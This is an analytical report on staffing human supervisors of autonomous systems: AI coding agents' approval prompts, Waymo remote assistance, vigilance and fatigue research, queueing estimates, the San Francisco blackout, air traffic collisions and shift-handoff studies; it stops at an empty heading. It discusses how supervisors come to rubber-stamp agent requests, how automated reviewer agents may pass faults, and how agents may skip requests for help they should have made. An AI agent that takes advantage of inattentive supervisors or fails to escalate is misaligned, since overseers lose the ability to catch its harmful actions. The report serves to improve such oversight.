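Anthropic found that fully automatic approval is about twice as common among the most experienced users as among new ones. One explanation is careless habit. Approval prompts interrupt people every few moments and nearly all concern harmless commands, so pressing Enter soon becomes automatic, and some users then turn the prompts off.

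The other explanation is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Reading each command is a slow way to learn whether the whole task is going well. A user who knows where the agent tends to fail can let it run, watch how the work is progressing and step in when it matters. Interruptions rise with experience, which fits this explanation, though they may only be replacing refusals at the prompt.

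Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they had stopped paying close attention. If they were paying less attention, the agent's improvement would make the consequences harder to notice for a while.

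The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. According to the Anthropic charts, it covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the results came out the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have preferred from the beginning to let the agent run, in which case experience did not change their behavior. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, so part of the rise may only reflect people learning to change the settings.

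Most importantly, the data do not include the harmful actions that users failed to stop. Anthropic could learn much more by placing fake harmful commands among ordinary ones, with users' consent, and comparing how many of the fakes users catch with the prompts on and off. Until it is known how many harmful actions users miss, both explanations remain possible, and both are probably true of some users.

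The more favourable explanation also requires people to keep watching. That is easy for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anyone who watched one of the January turns from start to finish would pass the half-hour mark, by which the performance of Mackworth's observers had already declined, and with an agent that never stops, there is no natural point to stop watching.

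Controlled experiments on people who review agents' actions are scarce. In one of the closest, published in 2025, Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, and some could check its steps as it worked. Involving people helped when the plan was good, but they easily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong. The participants were members of the public doing short tasks, so the experiment cannot show how professionals behave late in a shift.

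The evidence on older kinds of prompt is better. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues followed phone users for three weeks as they installed apps and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, the users heeded the warnings much less, but the decline was smaller when the researchers kept changing the warnings' appearance. This is direct evidence that people get used to repeated prompts within weeks, though a professional supervisor has more reason to read them than someone installing an app.

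### Breaks and limits on hours

There is good experimental evidence that even short breaks reduce the vigilance decrement. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock-like dial while answering flashes of light, and a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Similarly, under European airport rules, a baggage screener normally looks at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then does something else for at least ten.

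Breaks also seem to matter in ordinary work. Philip Tucker and colleagues (2003) analysed injuries at a car factory where workers had a break after every two hours. The risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. Factory injuries have many causes besides inattention, so the figure is only a rough guide for control rooms.

The firm with 60 agents can rotate supervisors for the same purpose, switching them between approving requests and watching agents about every half hour. Rest breaks are harder to fit in. If each supervisor takes ten minutes off every hour, the 40 minutes of judging must fit into the remaining 50. One difficult request could then use up the break, and supervisors who skip breaks when the work is heavy go without rest when they most need it.

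Breaks do not replace sleep. In an experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), volunteers slept six hours or less a night for two weeks. By the end they performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, and they were largely unaware of their decline. This is a problem for any policy that relies on people to report their own fatigue. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's only communication about fatigue was a memo reminding managers that drivers who felt tired could go home without punishment.

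The risk of an accident also depends on the time of day. In 2003, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined several studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that the risk was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Over consecutive night shifts, the risk rose each night, and by the fourth it was about 36 percent higher than on the first. A firm that gives the same few people all the night work, or schedules long runs of nights, therefore increases the risk even if nobody works overtime.

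Federal regulations limit working hours at American nuclear plants. Part 26, as revised in 2008, lets control-room operators and certain other staff work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and 34 consecutive hours off in any nine days. Further rules on average hours or days off stop a plant from scheduling the maximum week after week. A plant may waive the limits to deal with a threat to safety or security, but a manager must first assess the worker in person.

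The nuclear rule's daily limit of 16 hours allows a double shift. If a supervisor at the firm with 60 agents covers for a sick colleague, the two eight-hour shifts add up to exactly 16 hours. With travel and breakfast, the supervisor will have been awake for at least 17 hours by the end. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that 17 hours awake impaired performance on a hand-eye coordination task about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. The nuclear rule prevents extreme schedules and repeated overtime, but it does not guarantee that a supervisor is alert at the end of a double shift. For work that consists of judging requests, a firm would do better to forbid double shifts and keep someone on call.

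Limiting hours would not have helped in Tempe, because the driver was only about two and a half hours into her shift when the car hit the pedestrian, and she had spent about 45 minutes of it driving. Uber's rules at the time allowed ten hours of driving a day, with a compulsory break after four and a half. The company later cut this to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Both changes were sensible.

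### Fewer requests that deserve more attention

If people approve requests by habit, the firm can also try to send them fewer. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a computer reminder for each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders tend to involve complicated cases, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole effect.

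An agent can make fewer approval requests if it seeks approval for a whole plan. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* reports that Claude Code's users reject plans more often than single commands. A plan shows what the steps are for, which gives people something to disagree with. But people who approve a plan also approve steps that the agent will take later, perhaps in changed circumstances. He's experiment is a warning here too, because a wrong plan can be very convincing.

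Another way is to let software decide the easier cases. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an automatic review feature in the programming agent Codex that passes requests at the edge of the agent's permissions to a separate reviewer agent. People then see fewer requests, but they lose the chance to catch whatever the reviewer wrongly approves.

Suppose the firm installs a reviewer that settles 80 percent of requests and passes the other 20 percent to supervisors, including 95 percent of all the seriously faulty ones. Each supervisor now gets two requests an hour instead of ten. Faults are more common among these requests, at about one in 1,050 instead of one in 5,000, which should make supervisors a little more suspicious. But if they still catch 90 percent of the faults they see, the firm catches only 85.5 percent of all faults, down from 90 percent. To match the earlier rate,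 supervisors must catch about 95 percent of the faults they see. They might manage this, since they could spend up to half an hour on each request.

At the old pace of four minutes, however, two requests take only eight minutes, and supervisors would spend the rest of the hour waiting. The firm would have replaced a tiring stream of approvals with a watch much like Mackworth's. It could use the time for seeded tests and for checking a random sample of the requests that the reviewer approved. Without that sample, the firm would not know whether the reviewer passes 95 percent of the faults on to supervisors.

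## How many supervisors a system needs

The staffing ratio is the number of systems per supervisor on duty. It is 10 in the firm with 60 agents and six supervisors per shift, and it was about 43 at Waymo in February 2026. Waymo's assistants may still have the easier job, because the ratio leaves out how often each system needs a person and how long each request takes. Both belong in an estimate of the workload:

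hours of work per hour = number of systems × requests per system per hour × hours per request

The firm has 10 agents per supervisor, but the workload also depends on how often the agents make requests and how long each request takes. Each agent makes one four-minute request an hour, so together they create four hours of work every hour for the six supervisors. If each agent made one request per eight-hour shift, they would create half an hour of work every hour, which one supervisor could handle. If they still made one request an hour but each took 20 minutes, they would create 20 hours of work every hour, and the six supervisors would fall steadily further behind.

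### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers instead ask how many robots one person can run, a number they call the fan-out. The standard estimate comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by Olsen and Goodrich. A robot left alone eventually gets stuck or goes the wrong way. Its neglect time (NT) is how long its performance takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person then needs to get it working properly again.

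One full cycle lasts NT + IE, and the robot needs the person's attention for IE of it. The robot therefore takes up a share of the person's time equal to IE / (NT + IE). Dividing the person's whole time by this share gives the fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

Each of the firm's agents works alone for about 56 minutes and then needs four minutes of a supervisor's time. The fan-out, or the number of agents one supervisor can handle, is therefore 56/4 + 1, or 15. Sixty agents need at least four supervisors, which matches the four hours of supervision they require every hour.

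This is an upper limit, since it assumes that the supervisor never pauses and that each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes helping the previous one. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can increase a robot's neglect time just by making it slower. They add that interaction effort tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing, and that this effort is hard to time because it is mostly thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure the fan-out and the time a robot stays active, then use the formula to calculate the effort.

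*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) includes the time that vehicles spend waiting for a person when estimating fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds when its supervisor was busy with another drone, and about four and a half minutes when the supervisor had not noticed that it needed anything. Including the waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped.

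The most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds, produced the smallest reduction, though people still failed to notice problems. The largest reduction came with software that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, because its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a tool meant to help can lower the number of systems a person can run.

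People misjudge how long a robot can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can actually work by itself from the time its supervisor believes it can. It finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage in practice, and that the overestimate grows as the supervisor's belief becomes less accurate.

The 50 percent time horizon, a popular benchmark measure for software agents, is the length of task (measured by how long people need for it) that an AI system completes half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that it measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long anyone can safely leave the agent unattended. An agent that fails at half of its eight-hour tasks may also go wrong in the first ten minutes. Using its eight-hour horizon as neglect time would give a fan-out of 121 if each interaction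 took four minutes, which may be too high.

The formula has another weakness when supervisors approve requests, because it treats speed as capacity. A supervisor who spends 15 seconds on each request instead of four minutes seems able to run about 240 agents. The firm should therefore measure time per request among supervisors who still catch the seeded faults.

### Six seats and 31 people

Four supervisors could just keep up with the firm's 60 agents if they worked without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At that limit, the same work requires 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7, supervisors, which rounds up to six. The firm's six supervisors per shift, until now an arbitrary number, are about right for ordinary demand.

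Staffing one seat around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours of work. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, one seat requires about 5.2 people and six seats require about 31. The earlier minimum of 26 assumed that everyone worked five shifts every week of the year.

Requests do not arrive evenly, so some of them have to wait even when supervisors have time to spare. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long for telephone exchanges in 1917, and call centres still use the result. It gives the following waits if requests arrive at random, take four minutes on average, and go to whichever supervisor is free:

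| Seats | Time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | nearly all | grows without limit | about 21 |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 2 min 13 s | about 26 |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 34 s | about 31 |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 11 s | about 36 |

The shared queue keeps waits short. If each supervisor answered only their own ten agents, the average wait with six seats would rise from 34 seconds to between four and eight minutes, depending on whether a waiting agent can send further requests. One supervisor would often have a queue while a colleague had nothing to do. But sharing also means that supervisors see requests from agents whose recent work they have not followed, and they may need longer than four minutes to judge them.

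Breaks also reduce capacity. If each supervisor rests for ten minutes an hour, six supervisors are busy for 80 percent of the time they are working. To get back below 70 percent, the firm needs a seventh seat and about five more employees to staff it.

### When every agent asks at once

These calculations assume that the agents need help independently. On average, four requests arrive every four minutes, and by chance alone 12 or more would arrive in fewer than one in 1,000 such periods. But the firm's agents run on the same model and use the same accounts. If a login service fails at 3 a.m., all 60 may stop and request permission to use a backup.

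This creates 240 minutes of work at once. Six supervisors need 40 minutes to clear it, so the last agent waits about 40 minutes and the average agent waits 22. A supervisor can finish only two requests in ten minutes, so to answer every agent within that time, the firm would need 30 seats and about 155 employees, most of whom would have little to do on any other night.

Supervisors could also clear the queue in ten minutes by spending one minute on each request, and with 50 agents waiting they would feel pressure to do so. It would be better for the software to group identical requests, so that one supervisor can investigate the login failure properly and answer them all. But a wrong answer would then affect 60 agents instead of one, so a second supervisor should check it. The firm could also keep people on call and make sure beforehand that agents can wait for an hour without doing damage.

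### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo's figures show how little an outsider can learn from a ratio of cars to staff. Its count of about 70 people on duty includes the Event Response Team, which deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions. The fleet has since grown from 3,000 cars to about 4,000. If the number of assistants had stayed the same, the ratio would now be about 57 cars per person, but the best-known staffing figure still dates from February.

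A regulator would need the rate of requests to judge either ratio. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for that rate, and all seven refused to disclose it. California's data on stops allow a rough estimate. In February, Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. At California's later rate of 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 117 stops an hour, or fewer than two per person on duty.

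The published figures do not show that the assistants are mostly idle. California's regulator defines a stoppage as lasting at least two minutes, and if the figures follow that definition, they omit every question that an assistant answered in less than two minutes. They also leave out how long each answer took and how demand varied over the day. California now requires companies to explain how many remote staff they have available. This would be much more informative if companies also reported the busiest hour they have planned for.

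### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

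According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and its cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

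The delays in answering cars also affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

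The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service prevents new trips, but the cars already on the road still need help, and a car that has been helped at one dark traffic signal may need help again at the next. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

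Waymo and the city also describe the harm differently. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's later filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move, while the city counts at least four such incidents. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says in its summary of a March city hearing that at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval.

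Waymo's answer to the commission doesn't give the number of assistants on duty that evening or the length of the queue, so outsiders can't calculate how many more people it would have needed. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him. The signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend the service. The company has since installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

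Waymo's other main remedy reduces the demand on assistants. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Requiring fewer is reasonable if assistants almost always said yes and were right to do so. A long queue alone does not show that the checks were unnecessary. Judging that requires knowing how often assistants told a car to wait, and how often that prevented a dangerous crossing.

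The outage also showed a limit of fan-out, which assumes that robots do not affect one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free the cars in a certain order. That is hard if each assistant sees only one car at a time. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

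### Night shifts in air traffic control

For decades, air traffic control has had to decide how many people to keep on duty when little is happening. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for that airspace, had two controllers on the night shift. One had gone to rest, which was normal when traffic was light. The other was working two screens and two radio frequencies.

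Technicians were also servicing the radar and telephone systems. This left the controller without the usual visual warning of a conflict, and he spent time trying to phone an airport about a late arrival. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to him. He noticed it less than a minute before the collision and told the airliner's crew to descend, but the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller's instruction and descended, while the cargo aircraft was descending too.

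Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, published its report in 2004. It identified the immediate causes as the controller's late reaction and the airliner crew's decision to descend against the onboard system's advice. One of the systemic causes it listed was that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested, even though two were rostered.

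In March 2011, two airliners landed at Washington's Reagan National Airport shortly after midnight without a response from the tower. The only controller on duty had fallen asleep during his fourth night shift in a row. Similar cases soon came to light, including one in Reno, where an aircraft carrying a sick patient had to land without the tower's help. The FAA responded by adding a second controller at night at more than two dozen facilities. In the Washington case, the NTSB blamed lack of sleep, successive night shifts and scheduling practices, but did not list working alone as a cause.

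A second controller can wake a sleeping colleague or call for help, so the FAA's change made sense even though it did not address the fatigue. But on a quiet night one of the two may go off to rest, as happened at Überlingen, and leave the other working alone. A firm that wants to let night staff nap must schedule at least one more person than the work requires, and decide who returns when the work picks up.

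### The collision near Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near the same airport, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although the tower could staff these as separate positions. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) finds that combining the positions "was not the result of insufficient staffing". The tower had fewer controllers than its target, but enough were on duty that evening. Three qualified controllers were on break when the aircraft collided.

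Under the tower's procedures, the positions should normally be separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. When the collision happened at 8:48 p.m., they had been combined since 3:40 p.m. Nobody could establish why they were combined, because in June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring staff to log the reason. Some controllers preferred the combined position because it saved them from coordinating with a colleague and gave them a fuller picture of the traffic.

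About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft. If the two positions had been staffed separately, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters. Ten to 15 minutes earlier, with ten aircraft, he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed". He considered asking for a second controller, but a helicopter then left the area and the work became manageable. The tower's procedures and training documents contained no specific guidance on when to ask for relief.

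The tower's operations supervisor, in effect the shift manager, was responsible for deciding whether to separate the positions, and he thought there was only one helicopter at a time. He had been in that role for over two hours without a break, and the NTSB believes he was probably less alert as a result. Controllers normally get a break after two hours, but the rule did not cover their managers.

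The controller spent 60 percent of the last two minutes talking or listening on the radio. This is below the 70 percent limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite, yet the NTSB thinks he had probably become overwhelmed again. Radio time leaves out looking at the runway, checking the radar and planning what to do next. A deployer that measures its supervisors' workload by the minutes they have a request open will underestimate it in the same way.

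Staffing was only part of the explanation. The NTSB's summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach first among the causes, followed by the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. It also lists the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for assessing risk as conditions changed. The board recommends that towers log every decision to combine another position with the one that handles takeoffs and landings, with the reason. It also recommends that the FAA limit how long shift managers work without relief.

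The firm with 60 agents could make the same mistake with six supervisors on duty. If two of them are on break when requests surge, somebody has to notice and call them back. That person needs to see the queue length and should not also be answering requests. The firm can also decide in advance when to recall everyone, for example when ten requests are waiting, so that no tired supervisor has to admit to being overwhelmed.

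### The case for fewer supervisors

Better systems should need fewer people. If an agent makes half as many requests and each takes as long as before, the workload halves. The savings could be large, because at the February ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 people on duty and some 2,400 on the payroll. Drone companies have similar hopes for Part 108, and AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch as BVLOS Rules Near Finish Line* quotes the director of a drone school who expects one person to run tens or even hundreds of aircraft.

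Keeping unnecessary supervisors also reduces safety. People with too little to do get out of practice and become less attentive, and money spent on idle staff cannot go toward better agents or tests. A fixed legal ratio of supervisors to systems would therefore be a poor rule, since it would require as many people for a system that requests help once a month as for one that requests it every hour.

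But the workload may fall less than the number of requests. Suppose the firm's agents improve until each makes one request every four hours instead of every hour. If each request takes four minutes, the supervisors have one hour of work per hour, and two seats are enough. If the remaining requests are the hard ones and take 12 minutes each, they have three hours of work per hour, and the firm needs five seats.

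The surge does not shrink with the ordinary workload, because its size depends on how many systems share the fault. If the firm cuts its staff to two seats and a login failure stops all 60 agents, the last agent waits two hours instead of 40 minutes. A deployer that doubles its fleet while halving the rate of requests per system has the same ordinary workload but twice the surge.

Large teams have an advantage because random peaks in workload even out. With 600 agents, a single team of about 44 supervisors could keep the average wait near 34 seconds, whereas ten separate teams would need six supervisors each, or 60 in total. But those 44 people would be busy 91 percent of the time, and the firm would still need 58 to stay within the 70 percent limit. Most of the gain from a single team would therefore be shorter waits.

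To justify a higher ratio, the firm should first measure requests and handling times for every hour of the week, since an average can hide an overloaded Monday morning. It could then run a trial in which randomly chosen shifts have five supervisors instead of six, so that each is busy 80 percent of the time. The trial needs about 200 seeded faults in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90 to 80 percent. At two faults per supervisor per shift, the trial would take about two weeks. If five supervisors catch as many faults as six and stop no more harmless requests, the firm has a good reason to think that the 70 percent limit is too strict for this job.

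The trial would not test the surge, so the firm also needs a drill. It could make 60 agents in a copy of the system request help at the same moment, at night and without warning, while other staff cover the real work. The managers would learn how long the last agent waits, whether supervisors start approving requests without reading them, and how soon anyone calls for help. They should also check a sample of the agents' logs for cases where they should have requested help and did not. Fewer requests are a reason to employ fewer supervisors only if the agents have become more capable, rather than merely more confident.

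## Handing over between shifts

Each supervisor goes home after eight hours, but the agents keep running. A handoff gives the next supervisor information about the system, responsibility for what happens next, and authority to act. Ideally, the next supervisor receives all three together, but it is possible to receive any one without the others.

A briefing can pass on information without transferring responsibility or authority. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) describes how NASA gave its on-call shuttle controllers a 15-minute update every day so that they could step in quickly if needed. The controller on duty kept both responsibility and authority until an on-call controller took over.

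A supervisor can become responsible for a shift before they have the information or access to run it. Suppose the firm's rota puts them in charge from 6 a.m., but nobody has briefed them and their login fails until 6:20. They must answer for 20 minutes in which they could not see or stop anything. Authority can also transfer before responsibility and information do. If the access system switches approval rights to the incoming supervisor's account at 6 a.m., someone who has just arrived can approve a deletion they know nothing about while their colleague is still answerable for the shift.

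A shift handoff differs from escalation, in which a supervisor passes a difficult request to a manager but stays on duty and keeps all their other work. It also differs from a machine returning control to a person, as when an automated car requires its driver to steer. The driver was usually responsible all along, and may have only seconds to work out what is happening. Two supervisors can arrange their handoff in advance, ask each other questions and postpone it if something urgent comes up.

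### How air traffic controllers change places

American air traffic controllers follow a detailed procedure called a position relief briefing. (They use "handoff" to mean passing an aircraft to the next controller along its route.) The FAA's order on controllers' procedures, *Air Traffic Control* (2026), explains that people often forget relevant information or cover it incompletely, and that major problems occur when they rely heavily on memory. The briefing normally takes place at the working position and has four steps.

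The incoming controller begins with a preview. They follow a checklist and read the status displays, which show the condition of the equipment and any special procedures in force. They also listen to the radio, watch the traffic and match each aircraft to its flight information. They then tell the outgoing controller that the verbal briefing can begin.

The departing controller then explains anything the displays do not show, such as equipment that is not working normally, and covers the weather, the traffic and which aircraft are in radio contact. The FAA added radio contact to the briefing after controllers lost communication with aircraft several times. The incoming controller asks questions until they understand the situation, and the departing controller must answer every question completely.

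In the third step, the incoming controller states or otherwise signals that they have assumed responsibility. The departing controller releases the position and notes the time. Both therefore know who is in charge at every moment. If one person just leaves while the other sits down, it is hard to establish afterwards who was in charge.

The departing controller stays for the final step, a review. They go through the checklist, displays and written notes again for anything they left out, and watch to see whether the incoming controller needs help. They sign off only after doing both. The two controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete and accurate.

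Controllers should also write down each relevant fact as soon as they can during the shift, because the handover depends on these notes. A general briefing at the start of the day does not replace the briefing at the position. FAA's *N JO 7210.902 Duty Familiarization*, a 2017 notice, introduced a weather briefing before duty but specified that controllers still needed a full briefing at the position.

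In July 2026, the FAA added a requirement that controllers "reference" the checklist during the briefing. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes this as displaying the checklist during all phases of the briefing. That is stricter, because a controller could arguably reference a checklist by glancing at it once.

### The pipeline rule

Controllers, who run American pipelines from control rooms, have a looser rule. Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) introduced it on the grounds that a controller's error can start an accident or make one worse, while a good response can limit the damage. For gas pipelines, section 192.631 of Title 49 of the federal regulations requires each company to have procedures for when a different controller takes over, including what information the two controllers must exchange. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, a notice from the federal pipeline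 regulator, companies had to put their shift-change procedures into practice by October 2011, 16 months earlier than first planned.

The parallel rule for liquid pipelines (eCFR) requires companies to define what controllers may decide in normal operation, abnormal conditions and emergencies. Companies must also define a method of recording every shift change, and the roles of other people with authority to direct or overrule a controller. At the firm with 60 agents, if a manager can overrule a supervisor, the incoming supervisor needs to know which manager has that authority during the shift.

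PHMSA's *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018) defines controllers broadly enough to include someone who monitors a pipeline on a screen and tells a field technician to turn a valve, even though that person never touches the equipment. A similar rule for robotaxis would probably cover remote assistants, because it would depend on the effects of their instructions, not on whether they drive the car themselves.

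Unlike the FAA, the pipeline regulator does not prescribe the steps of the handover conversation. This lets a company fit its procedure to its own equipment, but controllers may also sign the form without a full briefing. In Pipeline Performance Group's *The Importance of Shift Change*, a consultant describes watching two controllers talk, after which the incoming one signed the checklist and entered the time, even though they had not covered every item. This is one anecdote from a firm that advises pipeline companies, but it shows why a complete set of signed forms is weak evidence of good handoffs.

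### What experienced teams do

Patterson and colleagues drew up a list of 21 handoff strategies and looked for them in 422 hours of observations from four workplaces: shuttle mission control, Canadian nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. Handoffs typically took one to 15 minutes, and every one they observed was a face-to-face conversation in which the incoming person could ask questions.

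In all four workplaces, the incoming worker also reviewed the current state of the system, and both workers delayed the handoff if something critical was under way. People could tell who was in charge from physical signs, such as who sat at the desk or answered the radio. One ambulance dispatcher considered it almost insulting for a colleague to plug in their headphones before the handoff was complete.

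Mission control did the most to support handovers. Departing controllers wrote a one-paragraph summary beforehand, and the two shifts overlapped by an hour. Departing controllers also explained their position on decisions that others might reopen. In one case, a controller told the next that a leaking power unit should stay off during the shuttle's return, so the next controller was ready to defend that recommendation. Supervisors of software agents could do the same after refusing a request, in case the agent or its owner tries again with the next shift.

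A handoff can also catch mistakes, because the incoming supervisor has not spent eight hours believing the outgoing supervisor's explanation. In 16 handoffs at mission control, incoming controllers asked 75 questions. Eight of those questions were attempts to detect errors, such as asking whether a colleague knew something for sure.

Nobody in the four workplaces repeated the information back to confirm it or covered topics in the same order every time, though safety advice often recommends both. Either practice may still be useful, since Patterson and colleagues recorded what people did without testing what worked. They also relied mainly on notes that researchers had taken for other purposes, which may have missed some strategies. A deployer can get good ideas from their list of strategies, but would need other evidence to choose among them.

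### The I-PASS trials

Hospitals have produced much better evidence. I-PASS is a patient handover structure named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver (the incoming doctor summarises what they heard). It includes both the fixed order and the confirmation that Patterson and colleagues never saw.

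Starmer (2014) led a study of I-PASS in children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then collected data again during the same six months of the following year. Besides the five-part handoff structure, the programme included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

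Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the other declines. Handoff conversations took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control hospitals, so anything else that improved safety over the year could have contributed. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100, which could be chance.

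The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates account for much of the improvement. Without them, the rate falls from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, a 13 percent drop. I-PASS may help most where handoffs are worst, but unusually high rates also tend to fall without any intervention. Because the hospitals introduced all parts of the program at once, we can't tell whether the five-part structure mattered more than having senior doctors watch and comment.

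*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study, covering 32 hospitals and several specialties. Harm that junior doctors attributed to a bad handoff fell by 47 percent. But this was again a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors reporting the harm had been trained in I-PASS and may have wanted it to work. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though a separate team analysed the data.

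The most important contrary result comes from a trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina in 2018 and 2019. All the units introduced I-PASS, but in a random order, so the researchers could compare units that had started with units that had not. Doctors followed the structure much more closely, but preventable injuries stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days of hospital care. The results are consistent with anything from a 26 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, so I-PASS may still have reduced injuries, but a 30 percent reduction looks unlikely in those units.

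*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that written handoffs were still better after 18 months, but that readmissions did not change significantly. A study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Research also still relies on weak designs. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), for example, again compared one hospital before and after training.

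AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, calls I-PASS the "gold standard" for handoffs. That is fair in the sense that researchers have tested it more thoroughly than the alternatives. They have shown convincingly that training makes people pass on more of the right information. It probably also prevents some harm, but how much is uncertain, even in hospitals. Most of the participants were junior doctors, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) describes it as an open question whether more experienced doctors will keep using I-PASS.

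### Texas City and Nogales

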